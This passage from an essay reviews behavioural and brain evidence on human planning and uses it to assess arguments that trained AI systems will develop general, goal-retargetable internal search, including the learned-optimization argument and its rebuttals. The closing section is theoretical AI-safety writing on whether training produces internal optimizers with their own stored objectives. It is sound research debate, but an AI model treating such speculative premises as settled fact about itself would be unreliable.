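Awareness ratings are reports about one's own mind, so Ho and colleagues added measures that don't depend on them. In one version, the obstacles disappeared once the 78 participants started moving. Afterwards, participants saw two positions and said which one had held an obstacle. Some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best path, which let the researchers separate planning from remembering what was nearby. In another version, people moved the mouse over an obstacle to reveal it. The ideal map predicted which obstacles people recalled correctly, which ones they uncovered, and how long they looked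 at them.

Looking at a maze or moving through it might also make some obstacles more memorable. To check this, the researchers showed the same pictures to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. The ideal map still helped to predict the planners' memories after the researchers had allowed for the effects of looking and moving.

The maze experiments give good support to one part of Wentworth's description. He said that planners attend to taut constraints and put off slack ones, and people treated obstacles in much the same way. The evidence for problem relaxation is weaker. People attended to the obstacles that mattered, but nothing they did shows that they first solved an easier maze and used the answer as a guide.

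The result also leaves open Lang's question of how a solver knows what to ignore. Ho and colleagues' program found the best map by planning with each of the 2^7 = 128 possible maps, which is far more work than solving the maze once with every obstacle included. They did not claim that brains do this.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that needs less computation. Their model starts to imagine what will happen, looks where the imagined events lead, and adds an object to its map only when the object turns out to matter, so it never has to decide in advance which constraints are slack. Wentworth's shopper, who remembers the frozen food late and then changes his plan, could be doing the same. But the maze player can see every obstacle on the screen, while the shopper has to remember the freezer at the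 right moment.

### Choosing places to aim for

Wentworth also thinks that planners break big problems into small ones. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tried to predict where people divide a problem. In their example, someone wants to walk from work to the post office, a trip she rarely makes. She stops at a café every morning, so she may find it easier to plan a route via the café, even if it isn't the shortest.

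Their model scores each possible waypoint by adding the length of the resulting route to the time a search program takes to find it, then averages this over all the trips someone might make in the area. The best waypoint has the lowest average.

To test the model, 806 people each learned one of 30 small networks of eight places. They made sixty trips, half of them only one step long, and while travelling they could see only the links from the place they were in. The researchers used the short trips to even out how often people visited each place, so that a good waypoint would not simply be the most familiar one. For each of ten trips, they then asked people which place they would visit on the way, and later which they would choose as a subgoal.

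The model predicted these answers better than two rival theories in which people divide a network into regions. It did best with a search program that looks one step ahead, then starts again and looks two steps ahead, and so on. Correa and colleagues compare this to de Groot's account of chess players, who return to a move and examine it more deeply.

A simpler rule, choosing the place that the largest number of shortest routes pass through, did better still. Suppose a town has three shops on each side of a river and one bridge. Of the 15 possible pairs of shops, 9 are on opposite sides, so the bridge is on 9 of the 15 routes and makes a good waypoint. The rule is hard to apply exactly because it requires knowing the shortest route between every pair of places. Correa and colleagues doubt that people work this out, so people may use a rougher substitute.

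The bridge is useful whichever shop someone is going to, which fits Wentworth's claim that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. But every goal in this experiment was to reach some place in few steps, so the goals varied as little as in his road trip example.

The experiment also depends heavily on self-reports, as Correa and colleagues acknowledge. Ericsson and Simon would be wary of a question such as "what location would you set as a subgoal?", because it suggests that the person uses subgoals. The instructions during the trips also told people that setting subgoals might help.

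People's movements are only slight evidence that they were using these subgoals as they travelled. When several routes were equally short, people took one that passed through the subgoal they later chose 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. Correa and colleagues think the gap is small partly because several minutes passed between the trips and the questions.

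### New prizes and new routes

In both experiments people coped with repeated changes of destination, so a person as a whole is retargetable, at least in small mazes. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that people plan each new route from scratch.

Their first experiment had 58 people watch sequences of pictures that ended in rewards. In an equivalent design with rooms and money, room A leads to room C and then to room E, which pays £10. Room B leads to D and then to F, which pays £1. People learn that A is the better place to start.

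In some games the researchers then swap the prizes, so that E pays £1 and F pays £10. In others they swap the routes, so that C leads to F and D to E. People learn about the change by starting from C and D, without going back to A or B. Either change makes B the better start, and the researchers ask people which start they prefer.

A habit-like method stores only the value of each starting room. It will go on preferring A, because nothing has happened in A to change the stored number. A full planner stores each step separately and works through them when it has to choose, so it switches to B in both cases. The researchers were interested in a third method, the successor representation, which stores where each start usually ends up. Leaving out a discount for later rewards, it values room A as

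V(A) = M(A,E) × R(E) + M(A,F) × R(F)

where M(A,E) is how often someone who starts in A expects to reach E, and R(E) is the prize there. At first this gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10. When the prizes swap, it gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1, and the person correctly switches to B. When the routes swap, M(A,E) is still 1, because the person has not started from A since the change. The formula gives 10 again, and the person wrongly stays with A.

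| Method | Prizes swap | Routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value of each start | Stays with A | Stays with A |
| Stored destinations | Switches to B | Stays with A |
| Full planning | Switches to B | Switches to B |

People's preferences moved towards B in both cases, but further when the prizes had swapped. People also took longer to answer after the routes had swapped. A mixture of habits and full planning can't easily explain the difference in preferences, because it would weaken both adjustments equally. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored destinations with some full planning. This would explain the slower answers if people fall back on full planning when their stored destinations are out of date.

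The result matters for Wentworth's argument because stored destinations allow some retargeting without search. A taxi driver who knows where every road out of the station ends up can take a passenger to the airport or the hospital without planning either trip, and an observer might credit him with a general search process. He would go wrong only if the council rerouted one of the roads halfway along. Switching goals easily is therefore only weak evidence that people search. Good performance after a change in the world is better evidence. People did worse after such changes than after changes of goal, though better than stored destinations alone would allow.

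The gap is evidence against the idea that one general planner makes all of a person's choices about the future, even in a task with six rooms. Wentworth claims only that people use a planner occasionally, which is consistent with the gap.

A full planner could also produce the gap if it learned about new prizes faster than about new routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study, simulated such a planner as one of its alternatives. Momennejad and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation in a second experiment, where people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. In one condition only the prizes changed, but in a way that required a different choice in a middle room. Relying on stored destinations fails here too, because they reflect the choices people used to make.

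Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, describe the original gap as slight and explain it without either kind of planning. Their neural network stores individual experiences and recalls the ones that resemble its current situation. In simulations, it reproduced people's better performance with new prizes. If they are right, the room experiment shows how people use memories but provides little evidence about whether people have a planner.

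### Giving up on a plan too early

The simplest goal-neutral planner would work out where each plan leads and only then use its values to rank the results. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people's reactions to losses interfere earlier, while people are still working out where the plans lead.

In one experiment, 46 volunteers moved among six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Each move won or lost points, and the volunteers had between two and eight moves to earn as many as they could. With eight moves there are 2^8 = 256 possible sequences, too many for most people to check. On half the trials, the volunteers had to choose the whole sequence before making any move.

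The researchers suspected that people would stop thinking about a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss. To test whether people would do this even when it was a bad idea, the researchers gave three groups of volunteers different large losses, often followed by a gain of 140 points. A plan that consisted of the loss and then the gain would beat one that earned nothing overall if the loss was smaller than 140 points.

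| Large loss | Total if the player looks past the loss | Points given up by avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| −140 | 0 | 0 |
| −100 | +40 | 40 |
| −70 | +70 | 70 |

The plan is worth 70 points, but a player in the third group who stops thinking at the loss half the time will on average value it at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0. He therefore has no reason to prefer it.

People in all three groups were more likely to stop thinking ahead at large losses than elsewhere, and the researchers found no sign that they did so less when it harmed their results more. Ordinary dislike of losses could explain some of this, since people treated a large loss as about 1.4 times as important as a gain of the same size. But a model that included both this dislike and stopping at large losses predicted their choices better than a model with the dislike alone.

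However, people often accepted a loss to reach the gain when the sequence was short and the loss came immediately. They were more reluctant when the same loss came later in a longer sequence, where they had more to work out.

Another habit interfered. One box usually led to a large gain on the next move. When people had only one move left, they could not collect that gain, and moving to the box would lose them 20 points instead of winning them 20. They still moved there about 40 per cent of the time.

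Ruthenis's account would lead us to expect these mistakes. He wrote that fear can keep someone from considering certain plans, and here a loss of points had a similar effect, though it was hardly frightening. The result also counts against the simple version of goal-neutrality, since people's values affected which plans they examined as well as how they ranked them.

Wentworth could still say that "stop at a large loss" is a general rule that works the same way for any goal. What counts as a loss depends on what the player wants, so a player with a new goal would stop in different places. To test this, an experimenter could train people to earn points and then tell them to lose as many as possible. If they kept avoiding the old losses, the rule would have the old goal built into it.

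The experiment is harder to reconcile with Schmied's view that planning is a collection of habits. A model in which people looked ahead predicted their choices far better than one in which they only repeated choices that had been rewarded. But looking ahead could itself be a habit, and choosing eight moves in a game is very different from choosing a career.

### How far ahead people look

In four-in-a-row, players try to place four pieces in a line before their opponent does. On a four-by-nine board, there are about 1.2 × 10^16 positions in which the game is still going, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. Researchers have modelled human play with a program that judges how promising each position looks and explores the most promising ones further. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling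 human planning* reports that the program describes people's moves well both in the laboratory and online.

The program searches about five moves ahead when fitted to people who had played for hours. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts this expert model with a novice model that judges positions more crudely and searches less deeply. The paper argues that the novice model better describes how people approach a game they have never played.

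People also adjust how far ahead they look to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, players collected gems on a map, in puzzles sorted into eight groups by how many steps ahead a player had to look to solve them. The study compared each player's first attempt, up to the point where the player turned back, with eight programs that looked from one to eight steps ahead. For each group, the program that matched most players best was the one that looked exactly as far as the puzzles required. Players may not have judged the difficulty beforehand, since they would produce the same pattern if they looked one step further each time they failed to find a route and stopped when they found one.

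We would expect that flexibility from a general planner, but the difference between practised players and newcomers is harder to interpret. Practice may teach players to recognise good positions in this game, so that the same search reaches further with the same effort, or it may build a new skill that is useless elsewhere. An experimenter could distinguish these by keeping the board and moves the same but changing the goal after people had practised, so that whoever gets four in a row loses. If experienced players still looked further ahead than newcomers, their search would be partly independent of the goal. If they no longer did, their skill would be tied to the original goal, as Stockfish's is to winning at chess rather than saving its pawns.

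### Mental tests and a common process

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as shape puzzles. Psychologists can summarise these correlations with a single number for each person, often called general intelligence or *g*. This seems to directly support the single mechanism claim, because one good planner would help with every test.

But the same correlations can arise without any shared planner. Suppose the mind has 1,000 unrelated skills, and each test draws on 300 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 90 skills. If a person's score is the sum of the skills that the test uses, and all the skills vary equally between people, the correlation between two tests is

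r = shared skills / skills per test = 90 / 300 = 0.3

Every pair of tests will correlate at about 0.3, and a statistician will find one common factor behind them all. Yet with ten tests, the chance that any particular skill is used in all ten is 0.3^10, or about six in a million, so probably none of the 1,000 skills is used in every test. Good health or schooling could also raise all of someone's scores without being a way of thinking.

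Weak correlations between tests don't rule out a single planning mechanism either. Correlations measure how people differ, so they can't reveal a process that works equally well in everyone. If everyone used the same planner for every test and differed only in what they knew, their scores might hardly correlate. Test scores alone therefore can't settle whether there is one mechanism, but brain scans can at least show whether people use the same brain regions for different tests.

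The network that Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen used for the room experiment is another reason for caution. Its combination of memory and attention to context also reproduced how people divide events into episodes and how they learn categories, which makes it a candidate for a single mechanism behind several abilities. But it works largely by retrieving similar experiences, so a shopper who only repeats earlier trips could use it for everything he does without having a general-purpose search process.

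### Consistent choices about money

Ruthenis offered people's wish to be consistent as evidence that capable minds tend toward coherence. Economists can measure whether people's choices are actually consistent. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues had people divide tokens between a blue account and a red one 25 times, with a different exchange rate each time. *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post on an early version of the study, reports a sample of 1,182 Dutch households.

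Suppose in one round a woman can have up to 100 blue tokens or 50 red ones, or a proportional mixture of the two, and she takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round she can have up to 50 blue or 100 red, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In each round she could have taken the bundle she chose in the other and had a fifth of her budget left over. If she always prefers more tokens to fewer, no single ranking of the bundles can explain both choices. Economists commonly measure such a conflict by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove it, which here is a fifth. A person whose choices never conflict in this way acts as though she were maximising one fixed measure of value.

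Choi and colleagues found that people varied widely in how consistent they were. Those who were one standard deviation more consistent had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and family structure. In the 2011 version of the paper, they also reported that people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent.

This is the best behavioural evidence for the coherence claim, since it connects consistency with success outside the experiment. It is still only a correlation. Consistent people may handle money better, but people with more money may also have had more practice with such trade-offs, or more time and patience for the task.

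Consistency in the experiment also doesn't require planning or much thought, because a rule of thumb is enough. Someone who puts every token in the blue account will never contradict herself, and neither will someone who always chooses equal numbers for both accounts. A person might also be perfectly consistent about tokens and still give up nursing for a job she likes less. The 25 choices are all of one kind, so they can't show whether her wishes about money, work and family fit together.

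In the 2011 version, Choi and colleagues found that younger people were more consistent than older people, which fits badly with Ruthenis's account of how values develop. He expects reflection to merge a person's many aims into fewer, which should make older people more consistent, since they have had longer to reflect. But the study compared different people at one time, and the older ones may have been less consistent because they had less schooling or were less comfortable with the computer. To find out whether people's choices become more coherent as they age, researchers would have to test the same people again decades later.

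## Brain evidence for a shared reasoning system

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this could happen with or without a shared planner. Neuroscientists can test for a single mechanism more directly, without relying on how thinking feels. They can check whether different kinds of problems use the same parts of the brain, and whether people who lose those parts get worse at all of them.

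### The multiple-demand network

Some brain regions are specialized, such as one that responds mainly to faces and another that responds mainly to movement. But a group of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, behind the forehead and under the crown of the head, becomes more active during almost any difficult task. The Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan named this group the multiple-demand network.

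Much of the early evidence for the network came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Researchers averaged the scans of many people, which can make two tasks appear to share a brain area when they don't. Suppose half the volunteers do arithmetic in one patch of the brain and remember locations in the patch beside it, while the other half do the reverse. The average would show both tasks using both patches, even though no volunteer used the same patch for both.

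Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, avoided this problem by analysing each person's brain separately. Forty people read sentences and strings of made-up words, and after each one said whether a particular word had appeared in it. Made-up words are harder to remember, so the researchers looked for the spots in each person's frontal and parietal lobes that were more active for made-up words than for sentences. They then measured the same spots during six other tasks, with 13 to 16 people doing each. These tasks included adding three numbers to a starting number, remembering four or eight positions on a grid, and naming the colour of a printed word that might spell out a different colour.

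Most of the 18 regions were more active in the harder version of at least six of the seven tasks. Nearby language regions barely responded to the difficult tasks, and another network became less active, so the increase was not brain-wide.

Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) later located the network more precisely in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*. They used scans of 449 people and divided each side of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into 180 areas. They compared a harder memory task with an easier one, a harder puzzle about shapes with an easier one, and doing sums with listening to Aesop's fables. In all three comparisons, 27 areas were more active during the first task of the pair, and ten of these formed a strongly connected core.

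Some of the areas near the front of the brain responded more strongly to the shape puzzles, and some in the parietal lobe responded more strongly to sums. The researchers checked these differences in two separate groups of 210 people. For any one task, the pattern of activity across the areas was almost identical in both groups, with a correlation above 0.98. Between different tasks, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6. The tasks therefore use the same network in different ways.

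None of these tasks required much planning. Holding eight digits in mind mainly takes concentration, whereas Wentworth's shopper has to put together a sequence of actions. The network might supply attention or short-term memory to other parts of the brain, in which case planning would be done by a separate system that relies on it.

### When the network is damaged

A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Patients with brain injuries provide better evidence of dependence. Most studies of them measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems where previous knowledge is little help. In a typical test, people see a grid of patterns with one missing and choose the pattern that completes it.

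Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients with damage confined to one part of the brain. The researchers used scans of healthy people to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to the multiple-demand network, and then calculated

weighted damage = sum over damaged points of (volume × probability)

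so that 10 cubic centimetres of damage, in tissue with a 30 per cent chance of belonging to the network, counts as 3. They did the same for the language network. To estimate how much fluid intelligence each patient had lost, they compared the patient's test scores with what healthy people of the same age and verbal ability would be expected to get.

The table shows the correlations between damage and performance. A negative number means patients with more damage did worse. In the fluency test, patients produce as many words as possible beginning with a given letter. The researchers first removed the part of the fluency score that fluid intelligence could explain.

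| Damage to | Fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand network | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language network | 0.04 | −0.28 |

A correlation of −0.30 means that damage to the network accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients lost. With 80 patients, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.49 and −0.09. In an earlier analysis of the same patients, Woolgar and Duncan's group found that the amount of damage to the temporal and occipital lobes, at the side and back of the brain, did not predict this loss. The network therefore seems to matter more for fluid intelligence than those regions do.

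People who introspect on their planning often notice words. If people can still reason after losing much of their language network, those words may accompany the reasoning without producing it. Woolgar and colleagues cite other studies in which people with severe language loss could still do many kinds of complex thinking. Their own sample is weaker evidence because they excluded anyone with obvious language loss, the patients whose reasoning would have been most likely to suffer. They also allow that children may need language to develop some of these abilities, so Ruthenis's reader could still be right that language and culture explain much of the gap between people and other animals.

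In a larger study, however, neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand network predicted reasoning scores. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave twelve pattern puzzles to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients with left frontal damage solved 7.7, and those with right frontal damage solved 6.5.

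The two studies measured network damage differently, though. Woolgar and colleagues measured how much of the network a patient had lost, while Cipolotti and colleagues measured the share of the patient's injury that fell inside it. Suppose one patient has an injury of 10 cubic centimetres with 5 inside the network, and another has an injury of 80 with 20 inside. The second patient has lost four times as much of the network but scores 25 per cent on Cipolotti's measure, against 50 per cent for the first. The comparison between patients with and without network damage was also weak, since only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had no damage to the network.

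Cipolotti and colleagues examined each part of the network separately and found that damage to one part, in the right frontal lobe, predicted lower scores. Their results count against the idea that the whole network supports reasoning equally, but agree with the finding by Woolgar's group that some frontal regions matter much more than most of the brain.

Connections between regions may matter as well. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) linked lower general intelligence in 241 patients to damage in frontal and parietal regions and in the nerve fibres that join them. It proposes that general intelligence depends on combining verbal, spatial and other information. Global workspace theory is one account of how the brain shares information across its regions. A system for sharing information would help with every test even if it were not a planner.

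### High scores and failed errands

Shallice and Burgess (1991) described three patients with frontal lobe injuries from accidents. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, they did well on a wide range of standard tests but had obvious trouble with two new tasks that required them to organise their own behaviour and set priorities. One task was a list of errands in a shopping area.

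*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a review of such cases, describes an accountant known as EVR. Surgeons had removed tissue from the underside and lower middle of his frontal lobes, mostly outside the multiple-demand network. His IQ stayed above 130, but he could no longer do his job properly, and simple everyday tasks took him hours.

Low general ability doesn't seem to explain problems like these. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies of patients with frontal injuries, Parkinson's disease and a form of dementia. Once the researchers had adjusted for fluid intelligence, the patients did no worse than healthy people on some tests, such as sorting cards by a changing rule, but they still did worse on tests of managing several tasks.

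The errands are more like Wentworth's shopping trip than pattern puzzles are, so the patients' difficulty with them is a reason not to treat a high test score as evidence of a working planner. But the cause of that difficulty isn't clear. According to the review, some patients can describe a sensible way to do a task and then fail to follow it. Their planning may be intact, since Wentworth's definition doesn't include carrying out the plan. Others may never have made a good plan. To find out, a psychologist could ask one group of patients to write down an order for the errands before leaving, and give another group a finished plan to follow. If the first group's plans were as good as healthy people's, the problem would be in following them.

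The patients may also have lost the ability to decide what to work on next. A puzzle comes with a stated goal, but someone with six errands has to keep choosing among them. Shah asked Wentworth what part of a person decides what the search works on from moment to moment. If that part can fail while puzzle-solving survives, then choosing goals and pursuing them are partly separate, which supports Wentworth's view. But choosing then seems to be an ongoing process with its own mechanism, which would be harder to replace than a single stored goal.

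EVR's case is also slight evidence against the claim that capable minds tend toward consistent preferences. He could reason very well, but this didn't put his priorities in order. The evidence is only slight because a brain injury is a poor guide to how healthy minds develop. The scans and other injury studies don't test the claim about preferences.

### What a shared region can show

Brain scans can show that two tasks activate the same region, but this doesn't establish that the region uses the same process for both. In the same way, a laptop's processor warms up both when it runs a chess program and when it edits a film, even though the programs are different. In Assem's study, the smallest unit of a scan was a cube two millimetres wide, which contains more than a hundred thousand neurons, so two tasks could activate different neurons within the same cube.

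*Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* describes two ways a brain region could be general. Each neuron might take part in many kinds of task, or the region might contain separate groups of neurons that each specialise in one. Both would produce the same broad overlap between tasks. Specialised groups can be close to others. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012), Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher found language-specific patches next to general-purpose ones in a part of the frontal lobe long known as a centre for speech.

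Using fine-grained patterns of brain activity, Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025) found in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* that the multiple-demand network represents rules about sounds and rules about images differently. This makes it less likely that the network converts every problem into one common form. But the network could still apply a single procedure to both kinds of representation, just as a calculator adds different numbers in the same way.

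Evidence from brain scans and injuries moderately supports the claim that people use some shared machinery for many difficult problems. It only weakly supports the single mechanism claim, which requires one process that makes the plans. It adds little to the range claim, which already has better evidence from people's behavior. It doesn't support carry-over, because brains could have evolved a shared network for reasons that don't apply to a trained AI.

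The scans provide even less evidence about goal-neutrality. The volunteers all had the same aim, to answer correctly, so the experiments couldn't show whether the network would work as well for a different aim. Assem and colleagues also note that researchers have decoded goals and rewards from activity in the network. This means the network carries some information about values, but it doesn't refute goal-neutrality, because any planner needs to represent its goal.

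### Goals in single neurons

Recordings from individual neurons can show how a brain represents a goal and the steps towards it. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice in a maze of nine platforms. Four of the platforms gave water in a fixed order, which started again from the first platform after the fourth. Each new task kept this repeating sequence but used different platforms. On their first round of a new task, experienced mice often went straight from the fourth platform back to the first, before they had ever made that trip for a reward.

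The researchers recorded neurons in the middle of the frontal lobes in seven of the mice. About 74 per cent of these neurons responded to how far the mouse had progressed towards its next reward, regardless of where the reward was. One might fire when the mouse was halfway there, for example, however long the route.

Some of these progress neurons also tracked a particular step. Suppose a neuron fires when the mouse is two rewards past platform 1. If the rewards are at platforms 1, 9, 5 and 7, in that order, the neuron fires at platform 5. If they are at 4, 6, 1 and 8, it fires at platform 4. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that groups of such neurons act as memory buffers, one for each step, and together hold the whole sequence. The brain could then represent a new task by activating the same buffers in a different order.

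The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The researchers predicted where in the loop neurons would fire in a task they had held back. They were right for 39 per cent of the neurons that distinguished one part of the loop from another, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The neurons' activity also helped to predict which platforms the mouse would visit later, sometimes tens of seconds ahead, even after accounting for its choices over the previous ten rounds. But the researchers didn't switch any neurons on or off to see whether the mouse's route changed.

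These recordings suggest that the brain only partly separates goals from plans. The neurons respond to progress in much the same way whichever platform is the goal. But the proposed buffers store a rewarded platform as a step in the sequence, just like the platforms the mouse passes on the way to it. Giving the mouse a new goal by editing the buffers would therefore mean editing the plan too. The goal might still be represented separately in a part of the brain the researchers didn't record.

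Some evidence for that kind of division comes from monkeys. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards*, a review, describes frontal neurons that represent a planned series of lever movements by its pattern, such as repeating one movement or alternating between two. Neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, instead represent sequences of actions by how much the monkey values them. This fits a planner that receives values from outside, though the two kinds of neuron could also influence each other throughout planning. In an experiment by Huys and colleagues, people stopped thinking about a plan once it reached a large loss, which suggests that values affect which plans people examine.

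The mouse results support retargetability fairly well within one family of tasks, because a new set of platforms required no new kind of neuron. They are much weaker evidence for goal-neutrality, because every mouse was thirsty and every goal was a drop of water, so only the goal's location changed. A stronger test would keep the maze and the loop the same but make some platforms places to avoid, for example with a puff of air, and check whether the same neurons still tracked the mouse's progress.

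## Arguments from selection and coherence

Evolution and neural network training are different processes, so we can learn little about AI systems from evidence about brains without an argument connecting the two. Several writers argue without that connection that capable AI systems will search for plans and pursue consistent goals. They reason from how training selects among programs, or from what happens to an agent whose preferences conflict. These arguments don't start from introspection, although some later rely on a picture of human thought.

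### Stored answers and short programs

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its results. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

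They expect some training processes to produce optimizers partly because training tends to favour compact programs. One of their examples is a program that must find its way through a single long maze. It could store every turn, or it could contain a method for solving any maze. If every fork has two openings, a stored route takes one bit per fork. Suppose the general method takes 1,000 bits. The stored route is then ten times shorter than the method for a maze with 100 forks, but ten times longer for a maze with 10,000. In the longer maze, training might produce the general method even though the program was trained on only one maze.

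Wentworth argues that training would favour compact policies because more settings of the network produce them. If a policy needs only a few weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to have particular values, the rest can vary, so training is more likely to find a setting that produces it. With ten weights that can each take ten values, a policy that fixes three of them leaves 10^7 possible settings, while a policy that fixes seven leaves 10^3. A setting chosen at random would produce the first policy 10,000 times as often.

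He then argues that the compact program will be retargetable, because a program that can pass itself a new goal can use the same code for every subproblem, while one with Seattle built in needs extra code for each.

The whole argument has five premises.

1. Training favours compact programs.
2. The training problems are so varied or so long that stored answers take more room than a general method.
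3. The most compact general method is search, and not a set of rules that leads straight from a problem to an answer.
4. The network has enough computing power to run the search, and training can reach it through small improvements.
5. Search works by solving subproblems, so a version that accepts new goals is shorter than one with a fixed goal.

Hubinger and colleagues add a small model of why variety matters. Training has P bits of selection to spend, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. It can spend them on tuning the network's reactions in advance, or on building a search procedure that does x bits of selection whenever the network runs. Building the procedure costs f(x) bits. If there are N kinds of situation and each needs a completely different policy, the selection applied in each one is

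(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. Suppose P is 1,000, each bit of search costs ten bits to build, and the network has the computing power for 20 bits of search at most.

| Kinds of situation | No search | 20 bits of search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 420 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 |

With 100 kinds of situation, tuning is spread so thinly that search wins easily.

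Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions, including that no two situations can share a policy. If the 100 situations fall into five groups and one policy serves each group, then N is really 5, and the network does better without search (200 against 180). Wentworth believes that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. If he is right, situations in the same environment will often share heuristics, which weakens this argument for search.

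The other assumption is that the effort needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify it by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. That justification is close to the single mechanism claim, so the model can't be evidence for the claim. A* gives the assumption some support that doesn't rely on introspection, but it needs a distance estimate suited to the problem.

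### Small weights

Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), disputed the first and third premises. A program's description length doesn't measure how long it takes to run. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

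A neural network can't do this, because it has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov imagines about 50 sequential steps, each with up to 100 million multiplications. Computation used for search can't be used for a better policy, so the best program within that limit may be a loose collection of heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly predicted that penalising long running times would favour heuristics worked out in advance.

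Vendrov also thinks that training doesn't favour short descriptions. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose part of a network receives 100 copies of a signal and has to multiply the signal by 10. It could use a single weight of 10, whose square is 100, or a hundred weights of 0.1, whose squares add up to 1. Weight decay therefore favours the solution with a hundred times as many weights.

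Lucius Bushnaq replied in the comments on Wentworth's post that the two preferences might be "equivalent-ish". In his sketch, training tends to find solutions whose weights can change in many directions without affecting the result, and a network has more of these directions when it computes fewer independent features. In the example, the hundred weights only have to add up to 10, so raising one by 0.01 and lowering another by 0.01 doesn't affect the result. This single constraint leaves 99 free directions.

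Vendrov had asked why, if so many weights were free, engineers couldn't shrink the language model GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. He thought models could be shrunk only to about half their size before they got much worse. Bushnaq answered that having half the directions free is already a lot, and that free directions may not match individual weights. In the example, all hundred weights are in use, and deleting one would change the multiplier from 10 to 9.9.

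Bushnaq wasn't sure that his measure was the same as description length, hadn't worked out the step about weight penalties, and didn't recall seeing experiments that used weight decay in particular. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence would be a crux for him. But it would establish only the first premise, and someone would still have to show that a search procedure uses fewer features than a good set of rules.

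Vendrov was more receptive to Wentworth's other arguments. He accepted problem relaxation as a reason to expect something like A* in trained systems, and recursion as an even stronger one. But he thought the recursion argument applied only to recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and not to transformers, the design behind most current language models. This restriction matters less now that many of these models write out long chains of reasoning and read them back before answering. He also allowed that search might work better in tasks without exploitable shortcuts, such as solving random mazes.

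One commenter thought it "nearly tautological" that training would find search, because training looks through all the programs that a network could run and some of those programs search. But many of the others would perform the task without searching. Gradient descent also has to reach a program by small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before any of it helps.

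### Where people come back in

Vendrov traces the belief that search is simple to programming. Programmers prefer short, readable code because their own time usually costs more than the computer's, and when computation is unlimited, the shortest solution to a problem is usually a search with a simple objective. A* fits on half a textbook page, but the length of its code is a poor guide to how many weights a network would need to run it. The third premise therefore rests partly on intuition, although the intuition is about writing programs rather than thinking.

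Human thought is an explicit example in an exchange between Vendrov and Wentworth about the meaning of "search". Vendrov used the word for processes that evaluate many candidates. Wentworth called that brute force and offered human problem solvers as an example of better search, because they spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agreed with this description but wrote that a person who directly evaluates only a few dozen possibilities is ["not very search-like"](S4). Neither cited evidence about how people solve problems. De Groot's findings on chess players support the description, at least for chess, but whether to call it search is a choice of words. An argument that training will produce "search" can therefore seem stronger than it is if the writer uses Wentworth's meaning and the reader assumes Vendrov's.

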